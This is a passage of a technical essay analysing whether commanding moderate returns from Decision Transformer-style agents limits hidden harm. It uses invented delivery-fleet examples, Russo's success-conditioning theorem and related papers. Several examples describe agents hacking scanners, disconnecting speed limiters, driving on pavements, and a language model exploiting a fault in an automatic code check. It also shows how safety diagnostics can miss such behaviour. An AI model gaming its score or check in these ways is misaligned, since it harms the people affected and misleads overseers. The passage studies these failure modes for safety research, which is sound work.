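An agent that accepts only exact targets can still imitate the top 5% of runs. *Generative Actor-Critic* says that people usually set a Decision Transformer's target at the highest return in the data or at a quantile above the mean. Its own method picks each target at random from the returns of the top stored runs, then adds a small increment to encourage exploration. Without the increment, this amounts to threshold conditioning, because picking a return from the top 5% of runs and then a run that earned it is the same as picking a run from the top 5%. With the increment, the two are no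 longer equivalent, because few or no runs may have earned the raised target.

This works for other ranges too. If the operator draws the target r from any distribution g, a run that earned r becomes g(r)/P(r) times as common. An operator who wants moderate runs could draw targets from the middle fifth of recorded returns, in the proportions in which they occur. No run would become more than five times as common, and no run from above that range would be selected. If the operator instead commanded the median return r every time, runs that earned it would become 1/P(r) times as common, which could be far more than five.

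For exponential weighting, g(r) is proportional to P(r)eʳ. Marks's appendix connects this to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a method that developers use to fine-tune language models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy π from the base policy π₀ is the average, over runs of the new policy, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log [π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

Here τ stands for a run. The training rewards the agent for its average return minus this divergence. Let Z be the average of e to the power R(τ) under the base policy, and let π\* be the exponentially weighted policy, which gives each run the probability π₀(τ) × e^R(τ) / Z. Substituting π\* into the definition gives:

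average return − KL(π‖π₀) = log Z − KL(π‖π\*)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the target of this training is exactly the exponentially weighted policy.

A KL penalty limits the average of a logarithm, so it can allow a huge increase in a rare behaviour. Suppose one shift in a million in the invented fleet hacks the scanner and earns 30 points. Selecting shifts with at least 10 points raises the share of hacked shifts to about eight in a million. Weighting shifts by the exponential of their return raises it above 99.9%. Marks is right to be nervous in this case, but the result depends on the units of reward. With a penalty five times as large, the weight is the exponential of a fifth of the return, and the share rises only to about 0.013%.

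Russo compares KL limits with the chi-squared limit that conditioning on success obeys. He proved that imitating successes gives, to a first approximation, the largest improvement possible within a certain chi-squared divergence from the base policy, where the data determine the size of that limit. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between the likelihood ratio and one, so large ratios count heavily. If the base policy takes an action with a small probability δ, a fixed chi-squared limit lets that probability rise to roughly the square root of δ. A fixed KL limit lets it rise to roughly 1/log(1/δ), which is much larger. For an action that the base policy takes one time in a million, a limit of 1 allows about 0.1% under chi-squared and 9.5% under KL.

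These figures are all for one round of selection. In the online training that Marks discussed, the agent's new runs go back into the data, and each round multiplies the shares again. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of tasks, repeated imitation of successes converges to an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest chance of success. If success means earning exactly 100 points, repetition leads towards an agent that maximizes its chance of earning exactly 100, even though the agent only imitates successes in each round.

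Cheating can spread quickly when an agent trains on its own runs. Among the 1,000 drivers described earlier, selecting the runs that scored exactly 100 raised cheating from 1% to about 9%. If the agent follows those strategies for whole shifts and trains only on its new runs, with the target still at 100, the next two rounds raise cheating to 50% and then 91%. Marks suggested always drawing a fixed share of the data, perhaps half, from the original human runs. In this example, that slows the rise, but cheating still settles at about 89% of the agent's runs.

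Marks had hoped that new behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to intervene. If a cheat starts in one run in 10,000 and hits the target ten times as often as honest driving, it makes up about half of the runs after four rounds of training only on new runs. Whether people can intervene in time depends on how many shifts the agent drives between rounds and whether anyone reviews them.

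## Which strategies reach a moderate return: skill, luck and failure

Commanding a return makes a behaviour more or less likely depending on how often that behaviour earns that return. When chance affects the score, very different drivers can finish a shift with the same score. A driver with 100 scans may be a steady worker on a normal day, a fast one whose van broke down, or a poor one who happened to find every customer at home. An agent told to earn 100 imitates each kind of driver in proportion to how often it appears among the 100-scan shifts, but it cannot reproduce the breakdown or the luck of finding every customer at home.

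### Two slot machines and a safe choice

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a one-move game to illustrate the problem. The recorded player chose each of three actions a third of the time.

| Action | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Big gamble | +5 or −15, evenly | −5 |
| Small gamble | +1 or −6, evenly | −2.5 |
| Safe choice | always +1 | +1 |

An agent that imitates the runs with the commanded return then behaves like this:

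| Command | What the agent does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | big gamble every time | −5 |
| 1 | small gamble one time in three, otherwise the safe choice | −0.17 |
| −6 | small gamble every time | −2.5 |
| −15 | big gamble every time | −5 |

Only the big gamble ever paid 5, so an agent commanded to earn 5 plays it every time, just as an agent commanded to lose 15 would. Its average return is well below the recorded player's −2.17. An agent commanded to earn 1 does much better, but it still plays the small gamble as often as the recorded player did, even though the safe choice always earns 1.

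More data does not help, because these shares are already what an infinite record would give. Selecting the runs that earned 1 discards every run in which the small gamble lost 6, so the gamble always wins in the runs that remain. No policy could produce such a set of runs in the real game.

Here an exact command does better than a threshold. Selecting all runs that earned at least 1 also includes runs where the big gamble paid off, and the agent's average falls to about −1.4. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 that ranks actions by expected score makes the safe choice every time.

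Paster and colleagues also proved that, assuming perfect learning, an agent of this kind can hit a target on every run if and only if knowing the run's final result would not help predict how the environment responds to each action. The small gamble does not meet this condition, because anyone who knows that the run earned 1 also knows that the gamble won.

Paster and colleagues found similar results in larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent usually played optimally but on rare occasions neglected the rightmost column, and the return-conditioned agent sometimes played as if that mistake were coming. In a version of the number puzzle 2048, where the agent won by making a 128 tile, it could not distinguish skilled wins from lucky ones. They also found that more training data did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

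These early results come from games and measure scores, not harm. But they explain why the close match Chen and colleagues found between target and achieved returns is weak evidence about a delivery van. The usual test tasks, simulated walking and Atari games, involve little or no chance, and an agent can often succeed in them by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. Text generation is similar because, as Russo notes, the environment only appends each new piece of text to what came before, which adds no randomness.

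Later work has treated the problem as a lasting limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it as a weakness that methods based on estimating expected returns do not share. *ACT* (2023), which proposes a variant of Decision Transformer, attributes it to "blind optimism about the dynamics". Optimism is a fair description when the target is high, and according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the initial target is usually set above the highest return theoretically possible. But an agent commanded to lose 15 behaves as if the gamble were sure to fail, so the error is better described as acting as if luck will be the same as in the selected runs.

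### Raising the threshold among 100 options

Russo's example with 100 options is a bandit, a one-move game where the player pulls one of several "arms" and receives a random payment. The recorded player pulls every arm equally often, so 1% of pulls are on the steady arm (mean payment 0.9) and the rest are on the 99 volatile arms (mean payment 0.5).

Russo gives the volatile arms slightly different shapes, drawn from Beta distributions whose two equal parameters lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Setting all of them to 0.5 makes the shares easy to calculate. (The steady arm keeps its parameters of 18 and 2.)

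| Selected pulls | Share of the steady arm | Average payment when imitated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| At least 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| At least 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.500 |
| Exactly 0.9 | 5.2% | 0.521 |

The steady arm returns at least 0.8 on 92% of pulls, compared with 30% for a volatile arm, so a threshold of 0.8 makes the agent more likely to choose the steady arm. But the steady arm returns at least 0.99 on only 1.5% of pulls, compared with 6.4% for a volatile arm, so a threshold of 0.99 shifts the agent towards volatile arms and makes it perform worse than the recorded player.

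A formula of Russo's gives the size of both effects. It compares the gain in average return from a threshold with the gain from the labelling method described earlier, which marks each run as a success with probability equal to its return:

gain from threshold / gain from labelling = √(I_threshold / I_labelling) × correlation

Each I measures how sharply one of the two tests separates the actions. It is the variance of the success chance across the recorded player's actions, divided by the square of the average success chance. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two tests, where an action's advantage is how far its chance of success is above or below the average. In the simplified bandit, at a threshold of 0.8, the square root is 2.6 and the correlation is 1, so the agent gains 2.6 times as much as it would with labelling. At 0.99, the square root is 0.97 and the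 correlation is −1, so the agent loses about as much as it would gain with labelling.

This is compatible with Russo's proof that imitating successes never lowers the chance of success, because the proof concerns success as the operator defined it. In the slot-machine game, commanding a return of 5 raises the chance of earning 5 from one in six to one in two, but lowers the average return from −2.17 to −5.

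The last two rows of the table show the effect of moderate commands. Commanding a payment of exactly 0.5, which is close to the recorded player's average, practically eliminates the only good option, because the steady arm almost never pays so little. Commanding exactly 0.9 does better than any threshold because that is what the steady arm normally pays. A target that is moderate compared with the best score on record may therefore still be one that competent behaviour rarely earns.

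### A steady strategy and a volatile one

A moderate command does help when a safe strategy usually earns about the commanded return and a dangerous one is more volatile. Suppose that 90% of recorded shifts follow the usual round, and their returns form a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. In the other 10% the driver tries risky short cuts, which also average 50 points but have a standard deviation of 20. For an exact target that lies d points above or below 50, Bayes' rule gives:

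short-cut shifts / usual shifts = (1/36) × e^(3d²/160)

| Selected shifts | Share with short cuts |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Exactly 50 | 2.7% |
| At least 50 | 10% |
| Exactly 70 | 98% |
| At least 70 | 99.8% |
| Exactly 30 | 98% |

An exact target of 50 reduces the share of short cuts by almost three quarters, because their returns vary so widely that few equal 50. A threshold of 50 leaves the share unchanged, since each strategy exceeds 50 half the time. At 70, almost every selected shift used short cuts and got lucky. An agent that imitates these shifts still earns only 50 on average, so it uses the dangerous strategy nearly ten times as often without delivering more parcels.

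Any exact target between about 41 and 59 makes the short cuts less common than they were in the records. At a target of 64, they make up half of the selected shifts. The formula depends only on the target's distance from 50, so an operator who cautiously asks for 30 gets as many short cuts as one who asks for 70. To protect against volatile behaviour, the target should be near what the safe strategy usually earns, which may not be low.

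The benefit also depends on the dangerous strategy having more variable returns. When the harmful behaviour controls the score precisely, as it did for the drivers who faked the weights, the same calculation favours that behaviour.

### What else earns 100 points

Bad behaviour can earn a moderate return for reasons other than volatility. A harmful plan meant to earn a high return may only partly succeed, and an incompetent driver may get lucky. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 shifts, and that each driver follows one plan all day.

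| Plan | Share of all shifts | Chance of exactly 100 | Share of shifts that earned 100 | Average on a new shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 80% | 10% | 80% | 100 |
| Fast, careful driving (130, or 100 after a breakdown) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 128.5 |
| Poor driving (60, or 100 with luck) | 6% | 5% | 3% | 62 |
| Disconnecting the speed limiter (150, or 100 in heavy traffic) | 4% | 30% | 12% | 135 |

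Commanding a score of exactly 100 halves the share of poor driving but triples the share of shifts with a disconnected limiter. This is because heavy traffic often keeps a speeding van's score down to 100, while steady drivers' scores are spread around 100. The twelve speeding drivers in the selected set were not trying to earn a moderate score.

Their records may also look harmless, because the traffic kept them slow. Suppose that a shift with a disconnected limiter has a one in ten chance of ending with an injury on the way back to the depot if the roads are clear, and no chance in heavy traffic. The expected number of injuries is then 2.8 across all 1,000 recorded shifts and zero across the 100 selected ones. An agent that imitates the selected drivers disconnects the limiter on 12% of its shifts and has clear roads on 70% of those, so it causes an expected 8.4 injuries per 1,000 shifts.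 This is three times the rate across all recorded shifts, well within the tenfold limit for this command, but an operator who judged the selected shifts by how they ended would have expected no injuries. Checking what the drivers did, including whether the limiter was connected, would reveal the danger.

Comparing the target with the achieved return would not reveal it either. This agent averages about 104 scans, close to the 100 requested, because the high counts from speeding shifts partly offset the low counts from poor ones.

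The poor drivers are a smaller problem in this fleet but could be a larger one elsewhere. If novices produced most of the records, those that reach a moderate target could come mainly from the novices' best days. The agent would then have the novices' skill without their luck, and could cause any harm that comes from clumsy driving.

### When moderate and ambitious runs share the same records

Ambitious runs that half fail become more common if the agent trains on its own runs. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that act under several commands, label each run with what it actually achieved, and imitate the pooled runs. It splits this procedure into two steps. Pooling averages the behaviour from all the commands, and conditioning then makes the actions that often led to the requested outcome more common.

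Conditioning improves on the pooled average, but the result can still be worse than the policy that was already pursuing the requested outcome, because pooling mixes in the behaviour of agents with other goals. In one example, a one-move game with two tasks, the new policies earned about 13% less than the old ones. Repeating the procedure can provably lower performance in every round, even with unlimited data and perfect learning.

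Retraining may mix behaviour from ambitious commands into the agent's response to a moderate one. Suppose the operator commands 100 on half of all shifts and 150 on the other half. Under the 100 command, the agent drives carefully and always earns 100. Under the 150 command, it speeds, which earns 150 half the time and 100 otherwise. The pooled data then contain one speeding run that earned 100 for every two careful ones, so the retrained agent speeds on a third of the shifts where the operator asks for 100.

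If each round of training uses only the latest runs, that share becomes a half in the next round and three fifths in the one after. After n rounds it is n/(n + 2), which approaches 1. This happens even though the operator never changes the moderate command and the agent is never rewarded for speeding under it.

One remedy is to collect data only under the command that matters. In this example, an agent that is only ever given the command for 100 keeps driving carefully. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that, for a single outcome, repeated rounds of this lead to a policy that is optimal for reaching that outcome. For an exact target of 100, that policy may drive carefully or cheat in a way that earns exactly 100.

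For several commands they suggest a correction that undoes the pooling. The programmer trains another network to imitate all the pooled runs, whatever they earned, and uses it to adjust the policy:

new policy = old policy for this command × (conditioned policy / pooled policy)

In the example, the old policy for 100 never sped, so the corrected one doesn't either.

How much the problem matters depends on the data. On goal-reaching tasks from earlier work, the correction improved results by a median of 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made the distribution of actions uneven, and 62% when they made the distribution of goals uneven. In a small navigation task where they commanded one goal nine times as often as the other, the uncorrected method failed to learn a near-optimal route to the rarer goal. An operator who mostly asks for high scores and occasionally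 for a moderate one would be in a similar position.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Several methods try to remove luck from the command. Paster and colleagues proposed ESPER, which sorts the recorded runs into clusters before training the agent. A network learns to choose clusters that help predict the driver's actions but not how the environment responds. The programmer then labels each run with the average return of its cluster, and the agent learns to act on that label. In the slot-machine game, each action could form its own cluster, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1, so a command for 1 would produce only the safe choice.

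*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) replaces the return with a learned summary, z, of the rest of the run. Training requires that z contain no information about the next reward or the next situation beyond what the past and the current action reveal. For a delivery agent, z could therefore record that the driver took the back lanes, but not that the lanes were empty that day. The paper proves that the agent's expected return under each z equals the return predicted for that z, if the records match the real environment and the networks learn perfectly.

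One test of the new method used a bandit where the recorded player favoured the worse arm. In one version, the better arm pays 90% of the time and the worse arm 10%, but the player pulled the better arm on only 10% of moves. Each arm produces half the successes, so an agent conditioned on success picks each arm equally often. The new method chose the better arm almost every time. It also did better than Decision Transformer on walking tasks with added noise, and on a slippery grid when the recorded behaviour was poor.

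These methods were designed to raise scores, and their effect on safety is mixed. In the fleet with the speed limiters, a command for an expected return of 100 selects only steady driving. Disconnecting the limiter has an expected return of 135 and poor driving has one of 62, so the command excludes both, even on days when the harmful plan partly fails or a poor driver gets lucky and the actual return is near 100.

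In the short-cut example, however, both strategies have an expected return of 50. Conditioning on that expected return leaves the short cuts at 10%, whereas conditioning on an exact return of 50 reduced them to 2.7%. The operator loses some protection against volatile behaviour at a moderate target, but avoids the disaster at 70. No recorded strategy averages 70, so the command can be rejected as unsupported by the data.

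Conditioning on the expected return also removes the advantage that cheats gain from precision. Among the 1,000 drivers described at the start, commanding a return of exactly 100 raised the share of cautious cheats from 1% to about 9%. Conditioning on an expected return of 100 leaves that share at 1% if the honest drivers average 100, but selects only the cheats if the honest drivers average 90.

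Yang and colleagues criticize ESPER for a related weakness: when two very different behaviours have the same expected return, the agent blends them. Their own summaries can keep such behaviours apart, but the agent finally draws many summaries, estimates the expected return of each, and acts on the highest. If the draws match how often each behaviour occurs in the records, picking the best of K draws is subject to the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/K. With a large K, the agent would disconnect the speed limiter on almost every shift, since that plan has the highest expected return in the fleet. An operator who wants a moderate result would have to replace this last step, for example by choosing at random among the summaries with a predicted return between 95 and 105.

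## Why the cost limit can fail once the agent acts step by step

If a share P(E) of recorded runs met a command, selecting those runs makes none of them more than 1/P(E) times as common as before. This limit protects the operator only if the agent then behaves as the selected runs did, which the third premise of the argument for a moderate command assumes. The slot machine example showed that an agent can lose points because it imitates the selected runs without having their luck. It can exceed the limit on harm for the same reason, even if the network has learned the conditional policy perfectly and the command is so easy that nine runs in ten meet it.

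### A road that is sometimes blocked

In an invented example, a van has one urgent parcel to deliver, and the last stretch of road is clear on 90% of days. At the final junction, the driver sees whether the road is clear and chooses between two actions. The ordinary action is to stay on the road, which delivers the parcel only if the road is clear. The drastic action is to drive along the pavement, which always delivers the parcel but has a hidden cost of £1,000. The recorded drivers took the pavement 1% of the time, whether or not the road was clear. The operator commands "deliver".

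| Road and action | All recorded runs | Recorded runs that delivered | The agent's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ordinary | 89.1% | 98.89% | 89.1% |
| Clear, pavement | 0.9% | 1.00% | 0.9% |
| Blocked, ordinary | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked, pavement | 0.1% | 0.11% | 10% |
| **Pavement in total** | 1% | 1.11% | 10.9% |
| **Expected hidden cost** | £10 | £11.10 | £109 |

The parcel arrived in 90.1% of recorded runs, so selecting those runs can multiply the frequency of any behaviour by at most 1/0.901, or 1.11. The selected runs stay within this limit, with 1.11% of them on the pavement, but the agent exceeds it. On a clear road, every recorded driver delivered, so the command to deliver changes nothing and the agent takes the pavement 1% of the time. On a blocked road, only drivers on the pavement delivered, so the agent takes it every time.

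The selected runs look safe because only 0.11% of them include a blocked road. Selection removed the days when a driver met a blocked road and gave up, but the agent still meets one on 10% of its days.

More careful drivers would not solve the problem. If they took the pavement in one run in a million, the selected runs would include it about 1.1 times in a million, but the agent would still take the pavement whenever the road was blocked, 100,000 times as often as the drivers did. If no recorded driver ever took the pavement at a blocked road, no recorded run that reaches a blocked road meets the command. The conditional policy is undefined there, and what the agent does depends on how the network generalizes.

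An agent that could not see the road would stay within the limit. It would take the pavement on 1.11% of days, because it would have to choose before learning whether the ordinary action was going to fail. In this example, being able to see the road therefore makes the agent more harmful.

### The likelihood ratio as a product over steps

Write hₜ for everything that has happened in a run before the agent's action aₜ at step t. By Bayes' rule, the agent takes that action with its recorded probability multiplied by P(E | hₜ, aₜ)/P(E | hₜ). The world responds to the agent with the same probabilities as it did to the recorded drivers, so those cancel when the two are compared. The likelihood ratio of a whole run is therefore:

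agent's probability / base probability = Πₜ P(E | hₜ, aₜ) / P(E | hₜ)

Each factor is the chance of meeting the command after an action divided by the chance before it. At the blocked road, driving the van onto the pavement raised that chance from 1% to 100%, so the factor is 100.

For a selected run, the likelihood ratio is 1/P(E), which includes another set of factors. If every run starts in the same situation, then for any run that meets the command:

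1/P(E) = Πₜ [P(E | hₜ, aₜ) / P(E | hₜ)] × Πₜ [P(E | hₜ₊₁) / P(E | hₜ, aₜ)]

The first product is the effect of the actions, and the second is the effect of luck. Finding the road blocked cuts the chance of delivery from 90.1% to 1%, a factor of 0.0111. Multiplied by the pavement's factor of 100, this gives 1.11, as the limit requires. Selection makes the drastic action a hundred times more likely after a blocked road, but stays within the limit because it also makes blocked roads about ninety times rarer. The agent copies the increase in the drastic action, but the road is still blocked as often as before.

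Researchers knew of a related problem before Decision Transformer. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a method that treats each step as "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward, then conditions on every step being optimal. This changes the probabilities of the world's responses as well as those of the actions. The method values an uncertain future at the logarithm of the average of e^V, where V is the future's value. A future worth 0 with probability 1% and −20 otherwise has an average value of −19.8, but the method values it at about −4.6, so the agent prefers it to a certain −5.

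Levine calls this risk-seeking and notes that the method works better in deterministic environments. For random ones, Russo summarizes his remedy as holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy. The error Levine describes comes from choosing before the random outcome is known, whereas the van on the pavement is responding to bad luck it has already seen.

### When the limit survives

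In a deterministic world, an action has only one possible result, so P(E | hₜ, aₜ) equals P(E | hₜ₊₁), and each numerator in the product cancels the next denominator. If h₁ is the starting situation, the product reduces to 1/P(E | h₁) for runs that meet the command and to zero for the rest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this cancellation in a proof about returns, first for exact commands and then for thresholds.

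The limit depends on the starting situation. If the radio reports the state of the road before the van leaves the depot, nothing after that is random, but the limit is still 100 on days when the road is blocked. The overall figure of 1.11 averages over good and bad starts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore require the commanded return to be reasonably common from every start.

Their proof allows for some error when the world is nearly deterministic. Let ε be the greatest chance, at any step, that the world departs from its usual response, H the number of steps, and α the smallest coverage from any start. The agent's probability of taking a given sequence of actions can then exceed the deterministic figure by up to Hε(1/α + 1). With H = 20, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.9, that is 0.42. This kind of error is tolerable for an average score, which is what they were studying. But the bound gives almost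 no protection against a harmful action that the recorded drivers took one time in a million, because the error is added to that base rate and does not shrink with it.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) gives a more encouraging result. It proves that agents of this kind behave near-optimally if the world is close enough to deterministic, and that their policies and values change continuously as a little randomness is added. Consistent with this, if the road in the delivery example is blocked on one day in 1,000, the agent takes the pavement on 1.1% of days, close to the drivers' 1%. But the likelihood ratio on a blocked day is still 100, so the overall rate stays low only because such days are rare.

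The cancellation also works only if the agent remembers the whole run. Yang and colleagues show this with a deterministic game of two moves, each 0 or 1, in which all four sequences are equally common in the records. The command picks out the two sequences with matching moves. An agent that forgets its first move chooses each move at random, so it produces mismatched sequences half the time.

Forgetting can be dangerous in less abstract cases. Suppose half the drivers fit winter tyres and take the mountain road, and the other half keep summer tyres and take the valley road. An agent that forgets which tyres it fitted will drive the mountain road on summer tyres in a quarter of its runs, which no recorded driver did. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, even without a command.

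When outcomes depend partly on luck, one way to keep the limit is to use a command that carries no information about that luck, like the learned summaries of Yang and colleagues. They prove, under the assumptions already mentioned and with a full memory, that the selected runs and the agent's runs then have exactly the same distribution. It follows that if such a command selects a fraction P(z) of the recorded runs, no run is more than 1/P(z) times as common when the agent acts as it was in the recordings. "Deliver" does carry information about luck, because knowing that the parcel arrived raises the chance that the road was clear from 90% to 99.9%. An operator could use "Stay on the road" instead, but that command tells the agent how to drive, and an operator who could list all such instructions would hardly need a limit on hidden costs.

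### Ten parcels and a target with slack

The factors multiply when there are more deliveries. Suppose the van has ten parcels to deliver in one shift, each at the end of its own road, and each road is blocked independently on 10% of days. If three roads are blocked, a command to deliver everything makes the van 100³, or a million, times as likely to take the pavement at all three.

An operator who wanted a moderate result might ask for fewer parcels. The recorded drivers averaged 0.1 pavement drives per shift, and the next table shows the average under three threshold commands.

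| Command | Recorded shifts that meet it | Pavement drives per selected shift | Most the limit allows | Pavement drives per agent's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 35% | 0.111 | 0.284 | 1.09 |
| At least 9 | 74% | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.44 |
| At least 8 | 93% | 0.102 | 0.107 | 0.18 |

The agent exceeds the limit under all three commands, but by much less when the command lets it miss some parcels. Under the command for at least eight, a blocked road at the first address raises the chance that the van drives on the pavement only from 1% to 1.2%, because most drivers who skipped that parcel still delivered eight of the others. Once the van has missed two parcels, it drives on the pavement at every further blocked road, so the harm is concentrated in shifts where it misses parcels early.

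This favours moderate commands, because a low target usually leaves more slack than a high one, meaning the agent can have more bad luck before only drastic actions will meet the command. But a low target can also leave no slack, as when an operator asks for a single parcel that must arrive.

Commanding exactly eight parcels would cause a different problem, since the agent could have no example to imitate. If the van has already delivered eight and the next road is clear, both actions deliver a ninth, so no recorded driver finished with exactly eight from there.

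### Russo's theorem and what it guarantees

Russo's results seem at first to contradict the delivery example. He writes in his abstract that exact success conditioning, his name for imitating successes, cannot "degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift". He also describes it there as a conservative way to improve a policy.

The theorem concerns a trust-region problem, a standard way to improve a policy cautiously. The programmer estimates how much each possible new policy would gain over the current one, then picks the policy with the highest estimated gain within a set distance of the current one. The distance is limited because the estimate becomes unreliable further away. To state Russo's version, let V(s) be the chance that a recorded run succeeds from situation s, and let Q(s, a) be the chance that it succeeds after the driver takes action a in s. The action's advantage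 is Q(s, a) − V(s).

- The estimated gain is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, in the situations that the recorded policy visits.
- The distance is the chi-squared divergence between the new and old action probabilities in each situation, weighted by how often successful runs visit it.
- The maximum distance comes from the "action-influence" of each situation, with the same weights. Action-influence is the quantity called I in the bandit with 100 options: the variance of Q(s, a) over the recorded policy's actions, divided by V(s)².

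Russo proves that success conditioning solves this problem exactly. He also proves that three quantities are equal in every situation: the relative improvement from following the new policy for one step, the chi-squared divergence between the policies, and the action-influence. At the blocked road they come out like this:

- Relative improvement: the chance of delivery rises from 0.01 to 1, and (1 − 0.01)/0.01 = 99.
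- Policy change: the pavement's likelihood ratio is 100 and the ordinary action's is 0, so the divergence is 0.01 × (100 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0 − 1)² = 99.
- Action-influence: the variance of the chance of delivery is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and dividing by 0.01² gives 99.

On a clear road all three are zero, since every action delivers.

The theorem guarantees that the agent succeeds at least as often as the recorded drivers from every situation. In this example, deliveries rise from 90.1% to 100%, but every extra delivery is also an extra pavement drive, and the expected hidden cost rises from £10 to £109. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover hidden cost. Russo is right that the shift in behaviour does not endanger success, but an operator who worries about a flawed score needs a guarantee that covers hidden cost too.

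The word "conservative" also needs qualifying. A fixed chi-squared limit keeps rare actions fairly rare, but in success conditioning the limit comes from the data. If the recorded drivers drive on the pavement with probability δ, the action-influence at a blocked road is (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is one in a million, this is 999,999, exactly enough to let the agent drive on the pavement every time. The limit loosens as the drastic action becomes rarer, so it never restrains the agent here.

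### Situations in successful runs and situations the agent meets

Russo warns against confusing how often a situation occurs in successful recorded runs with how often it occurs under the policy that imitates those runs. The two frequencies differ because the new policy cannot copy what he calls the "lucky draws" in the successful runs.

He also gives a formula for the first count:

visits in successful runs = visits in all recorded runs × V(s) / overall chance of success

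The blocked road accounts for 10% × 0.01/0.901, or 0.11%, of successful runs. Weighted by successful runs, the average policy change is 0.0011 × 99, or about 0.11. This matches the 11% relative improvement in deliveries, from 90.1% to 100%. Averaged over the agent's own days, the policy change is 10% × 99, or 9.9, which is 90 times larger.

The difference matters because Russo proposes the smaller number as a diagnostic. A programmer can estimate it before deployment, without collecting new runs, by comparing the two policies along successful runs kept out of the training data. This is a good way to predict how much the success rate will improve, but it would be badly misleading as a check on safety. On average, only one of 1,000 held-out runs combines a blocked road with a delivery. With probability 37% none does, and then the diagnostic is zero. Averaging over failed runs as well would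 reveal the problem, because about 100 of the 1,000 runs reached a blocked road. Even this would not be enough in tasks where the agent's actions lead it into situations that the drivers seldom met.

Russo says the two counts match in deterministic environments, such as text generation. They match only if the start is also fixed, which for a language model means a fixed prompt. Suppose a developer gives a model coding problems, keeps the answers that pass an automatic check, and trains the model to imitate them. The model always solves the easy 90% of problems. On the hard ones it passes 1% of the time, always by exploiting a fault in the check, so 0.11% of the passing answers exploit the fault. If the retrained model learns perfectly, it exploits the fault on every hard problem, or 10% of all problems. The developer would therefore have to work out the limit separately for each prompt.

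### A cost limit from chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence does yield a limit on hidden cost, though a weaker one than a cap on the likelihood ratio. The change in expected cost is the base policy's average of (likelihood ratio − 1) × (cost − average cost). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Russo uses to prove his theorem, then gives:

expected cost under the new policy ≤ expected cost under the base policy + √χ² × standard deviation of cost under the base policy

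At the blocked road, the drivers' average cost is £10 and the standard deviation is £99.50. The divergence is 99, and its square root is 9.95, so the limit is £10 + 9.95 × £99.50 = £1,000, exactly the agent's cost. Over all days, the divergence is 9.9, the limit is £323 and the agent's actual cost is £109. If the operator mistakenly used the diagnostic value of 0.11 as the divergence, the formula would give a limit of £43, which the agent would far exceed.

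Unlike the quantilizer's limit, this one holds even when hidden costs can be negative. In the earlier case of drivers whose crashes and first aid cancelled out, the 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9, which allows an expected loss of about £42,000. The actual loss is £10,000.

The drawback is that the operator needs to know the standard deviation of the cost, and rare disasters make it very large. Suppose the base policy causes a £10 million accident one time in a million. The average cost is £10, but the standard deviation is £10,000, so a divergence of 1 allows an expected cost of up to £10,010. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 also has a divergence of 1, but its cap on the likelihood ratio limits the expected cost to £20.

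Long tasks weaken the chi-squared limit further. When the stages of a task are independent, their values of 1 + χ² multiply together. For the shift with ten roads and a command to deliver everything, the product is 10.9 to the power of ten, or about 24 billion. Calculating a limit for each road separately and adding the results gives £3,230, much closer to the actual cost of £1,090. But the operator can do this only if they know how often the agent will reach each kind of situation, which they can't learn from records of successful runs.

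## What learning error does to the guarantee

At the blocked road, the agent exceeded the limit on harm even though its network had learned the conditional policy perfectly. Real networks learn it only approximately, and the fourth premise of the argument for a moderate command is that the trained network comes close to the exact policy. Training brings it close as measured by prediction loss, but a low loss is weak evidence of how often the agent will do something that no recorded driver did.

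### A small loss and an unlimited likelihood ratio

When the actions are discrete, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the action the driver took. The exact conditional policy has the lowest possible average loss, and a network's excess loss is its average loss minus that minimum.

Suppose a network copies the exact policy, except that at every step it gives 0.1% probability to an action no driver ever took, such as reversing down a slip road. Every recorded action then gets 99.9% of its probability under the exact policy, so the excess loss is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 per step, which most programmers would consider very small. But over a shift of 1,000 steps, the chance that the agent reverses down a slip road at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The likelihood ratio for that action is infinite, because the drivers' probability of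 taking it was zero.

This happens because the loss is an average over the actions the drivers took. The loss is high if the network leaves out something they often did, but adding something they never did raises it only by taking probability away from the actions they did take.

A programmer could discard every action to which the network gives a probability below 1%. That would fix this example, but it would also discard rare actions that drivers took for good reasons. It would not help where the network is badly wrong, which is most likely at rare commands.

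### Why errors can gather at rare commands

Suppose all runs are equally long and 0.1% of the recorded runs earned a certain return. Those runs contribute about 0.1% of the training loss. Suppose also that the network is perfect for every other return, but for this one it gives the slip-road action a probability of 63% at every step. Its excess loss on those runs is 1 per step, which adds 0.001 to the average. The programmer sees the same figure as before, but an agent told to earn that return will almost certainly reverse down a slip road within a few steps.

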